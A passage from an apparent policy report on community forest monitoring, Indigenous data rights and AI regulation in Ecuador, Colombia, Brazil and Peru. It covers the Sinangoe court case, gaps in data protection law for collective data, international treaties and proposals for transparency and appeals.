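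People who attack land and environmental defenders often go unpunished. Laura Furones of Global Witness says in Inter Press Service's *146 Land and Environmental Defenders Killed or Disappeared in 2024* (2025) that impunity leaves "little disincentive for violence to stop". Inside Climate News' *Environmental Defenders Remain Among World's Most Targeted Activists* reports that governments and companies increasingly bring criminal charges against defenders, for example in Ecuador.

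If a prosecutor can open a case from a satellite image, no villager has to be the named witness. A photograph taken on the ground is riskier, since loggers can often guess who took it. allAfrica's *At Least 124 Land and Environmental Defenders Killed Globally in 2025* (2026) describes how communities also protect themselves collectively, through patrols, early-warning systems and monitoring networks. One example is the Kakataibo Indigenous Guard in Peru, whose commander says the work is now "more dangerous than ever".

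### How Sinangoe challenged 52 mining concessions

The A'i Cofán community of Sinangoe, in northern Ecuador, used its own monitoring to win a major court case. Residents learned that the government had granted mining concessions on their land when their guard found dredges during a patrol around 2018. Context's *In Ecuador's Amazon, indigenous forest defense gains legal ground* reports that camera traps in the forest filmed miners as well as jaguars, and that the footage was useful in court.

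A judge suspended the mining. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, the state appealed and lost, and the appeals court also found violations of the community's rights and the rights of nature. Rainforest Rescue's *Ecuador constitutional court backs indigenous people in fight against gold mining* reports that the responsible institutions and companies did not recognise these rulings.

The Constitutional Court took up the case to set a precedent and visited the territory. In January 2022, it found violations of rights including prior consultation, water, culture and territory, according to Amnesty International's *Constitutional Court ruling to protect Indigenous peoples from mining projects* (2022). The decision upheld the suspension of 52 concessions across 32,000 hectares. NetNewsLedger's *In Ecuador's Amazon, Indigenous forest defense gains legal ground* (2022) reports that the court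 also required communities' permission before major extractive projects on their land.

The cameras were probably not decisive. The main legal failure was the lack of proper consultation, which documents and testimony could establish without photographs. The patrols mattered most at the start, because the community could not challenge a concession it did not know about. These accounts do not mention AI. AI might have sorted the footage faster, but the community would still have needed lawyers, an organised guard and a court prepared to rule against the government.

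A year after the ruling, Amazon Frontlines, which supports the Sinangoe community, said the government was still failing to comply. In November 2026, Sinangoe and four other Indigenous peoples asked the same court for a public hearing before it decides whether a 2025 law on protected areas is constitutional, according to Ecuadorinmediato's *Nacionalidades indígenas piden audiencia ante la Corte antes de un fallo* (2026).

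In ruling T-283 of 2026, Colombia's Constitutional Court also supported a community's refusal, protecting the Nonuya de Villazul reservation in a dispute over a planned carbon-credit project (El Espectador, *Corte Constitucional protege a resguardo indígena en controversia por bonos de carbono*, 2026). Díaz Díaz (2026), in *Bonos de carbono*, reads the ruling as recognising a right to say no. A community could try the same argument against a biodiversity-credit scheme, although a court would have to extend the reasoning beyond carbon credits.

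### What individual data protection leaves out

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, protects information about an identified or identifiable person. If a camera trap photographs a woman's face, she can generally ask who holds the picture and what they are doing with it.

Much of a community's sensitive information does not identify any individual. A map of medicinal plants or a chart of the weeks when most hunters are away has no individual subject who could object to it. Removing names, the usual privacy remedy, takes data outside Brazil's data protection law (LGPD) but leaves the map just as useful to a trespasser. Sarmento, Mucelin and Antunes (2026), in *A delicada proteção dos dados indígenas*, argue that guarantees for individuals are not enough to protect a group, and that this gap affects Indigenous territories, health and protection from biopiracy.

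Under individual consent, one resident could agree to publish knowledge that belongs to the whole community. Brazil's data protection law (LGPD) allows collective lawsuits, but these help little when the data are not personal. The law also exempts processing done solely for public security or criminal investigation, so a picture of someone may lose much of its protection once it reaches the police.

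Brazil's 2015 biodiversity law requires prior informed consent for access to traditional knowledge associated with genetic resources, when the source of that knowledge is identifiable. This requirement could cover a healer's use of a plant, but not a map of hunting paths. A voluntary data agreement could cover both, but it would bind only those who sign it.

### Which international rules bind

| Instrument | What it adds | Legal force |
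|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 169 (1989) | Consultation with Indigenous and tribal peoples, and recognition of their land rights | Binds countries that ratified it, including Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru |
| Escazú Agreement (2018) | Access to environmental information, participation and justice, and protection of defenders | Binds its parties, including Colombia and Ecuador; Brazil and Peru had signed but not ratified it by the end of 2025 |
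| Kunming-Montreal biodiversity framework (2022) | Global targets for 2030 on protected areas, data and participation | Not binding in itself, though the convention behind it is a treaty |

Convention 169, from the UN's labour agency, requires governments to consult Indigenous and tribal peoples before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them directly. Consultation must aim for agreement or consent, but the convention gives no general veto, so Ecuador's court went further than its text. A state plan to put surveillance cameras in an Indigenous territory would probably require consultation, but a foreign laboratory's download of open recordings of the same forest probably would not. Perversely, the duty to consult is also partly why Project Guacamaya's developers have no direct contact with communities.

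The Escazú Agreement, a Latin American and Caribbean treaty, is the most useful of the three for finding out how a monitoring system works, because it requires governments to publish environmental information and answer requests for it. They must also prevent, investigate and punish attacks on environmental defenders. Ratification does not guarantee protection, however. Colombia is a party and still had the most killings of defenders in 2025.

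The biodiversity framework's Target 3 calls for conserving 30% of land and sea by 2030 while respecting Indigenous rights. Target 13 covers benefit-sharing, the purpose of the Cali Fund. Under Target 21, governments should make the best available data accessible, but traditional knowledge should be accessible to others only with free, prior and informed consent. Target 22 covers participation, access to justice, rights over land and the protection of defenders. Countries report their progress but face no penalty for missing a target. A government could therefore publicise its progress towards 30% while neglecting Target 22, for instance by creating a park on land that a community has spent years trying to title.

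### National AI rules

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024, and the lower house was still considering it at the end of 2025. The Senate's version puts the strictest duties on high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, public services and law enforcement. These duties might cover software that helps police decide whom to pursue, but probably not software that identifies birds. The separate bill on AI and drones in environmental protection would apply directly to conservation, but it was still in committee in November 2026.

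Colombia adopted a national AI policy in February 2025, and its government sent a general AI bill to Congress that July. The policy assigns tasks to public agencies but creates no right that a villager could enforce. Peru has gone further by passing an AI law in 2023 and issuing a detailed regulation in September 2025, which takes effect in stages. The regulation restricts some kinds of surveillance and sets duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and access to social programmes. It does not list wildlife monitoring as high-risk, but a camera network that identified people could raise other issues under it.

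These rules share a weakness with the LGPD because their risk categories mostly concern harm to individuals. If a model misses a threatened frog and a regulator then approves a mine, a whole valley may suffer even though the decision was not about any one person. Environmental licensing law is better suited to that case. Comini suggests that governments may need to regulate how monitoring tools are deployed when they collect sensitive data. Such regulation would cover a forest camera whether or not it used AI.

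### Transparency that someone can use

Published accuracy figures are most useful to a regulator or a community's lawyer when they are specific to a region and species. If a mining company's survey reports no threatened frogs, the lawyer could ask how often the software detects those frogs in similar forest. The global BirdNET test includes regional results for birds, but researchers ran it, not a permitting agency. A regulator could require every AI-assisted survey to include a small local test using expert-labelled recordings, and the company applying for the permit could pay the added cost.

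An impact assessment before deployment would show residents who is likely to appear in the pictures, who will see them, and what happens when the model is wrong. Residents could then object before the cameras arrive. Warddeken's rangers in Australia came close to this by consulting at length about safeguards before adopting MegaDetector, although a consultation is not a published assessment. Most projects in the 2017 camera-trap survey had no advance procedure even for pictures of people. Milner-Gulland (2024), in *Now is the time for conservationists to stand up for social justice*, observes that conservationists still mostly involve residents after choosing the site or approach, when an assessment could change little.

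Open contracts would let journalists, public auditors and residents find out who owns the data and the trained model, what the service costs, and what happens if a partner leaves. Project Guacamaya's memorandum is confidential, while Savimbo publishes how it divides revenue from credits and Amazon.ia's draft includes a budget. The Escazú Agreement asks governments to promote access to environmental information in contracts that involve public resources, so a Colombian journalist would have grounds to request parts of such a contract. The terms can be published without revealing the coordinates of a nest or the name of a monitor.

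A farmer or herder also needs a way to contest an automated finding. INPE's online review service gives Brazilian landowners one, though small farmers may struggle to use it. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, gives people the right to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, but it does not require a human to carry out the review. An embargo signed by an official may not count as solely automated. A herder stopped by a patrol because of a camera alert may have no written decision to appeal.

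INPE or a state agency could accept appeals in person at a local office, where staff would help the farmer with the map files. Suspending the penalty during the appeal would save a family from missing a planting season, but large offenders could appeal just to gain time. The government could limit the suspension to small farms and a single appeal, and set a deadline for the agency to answer.
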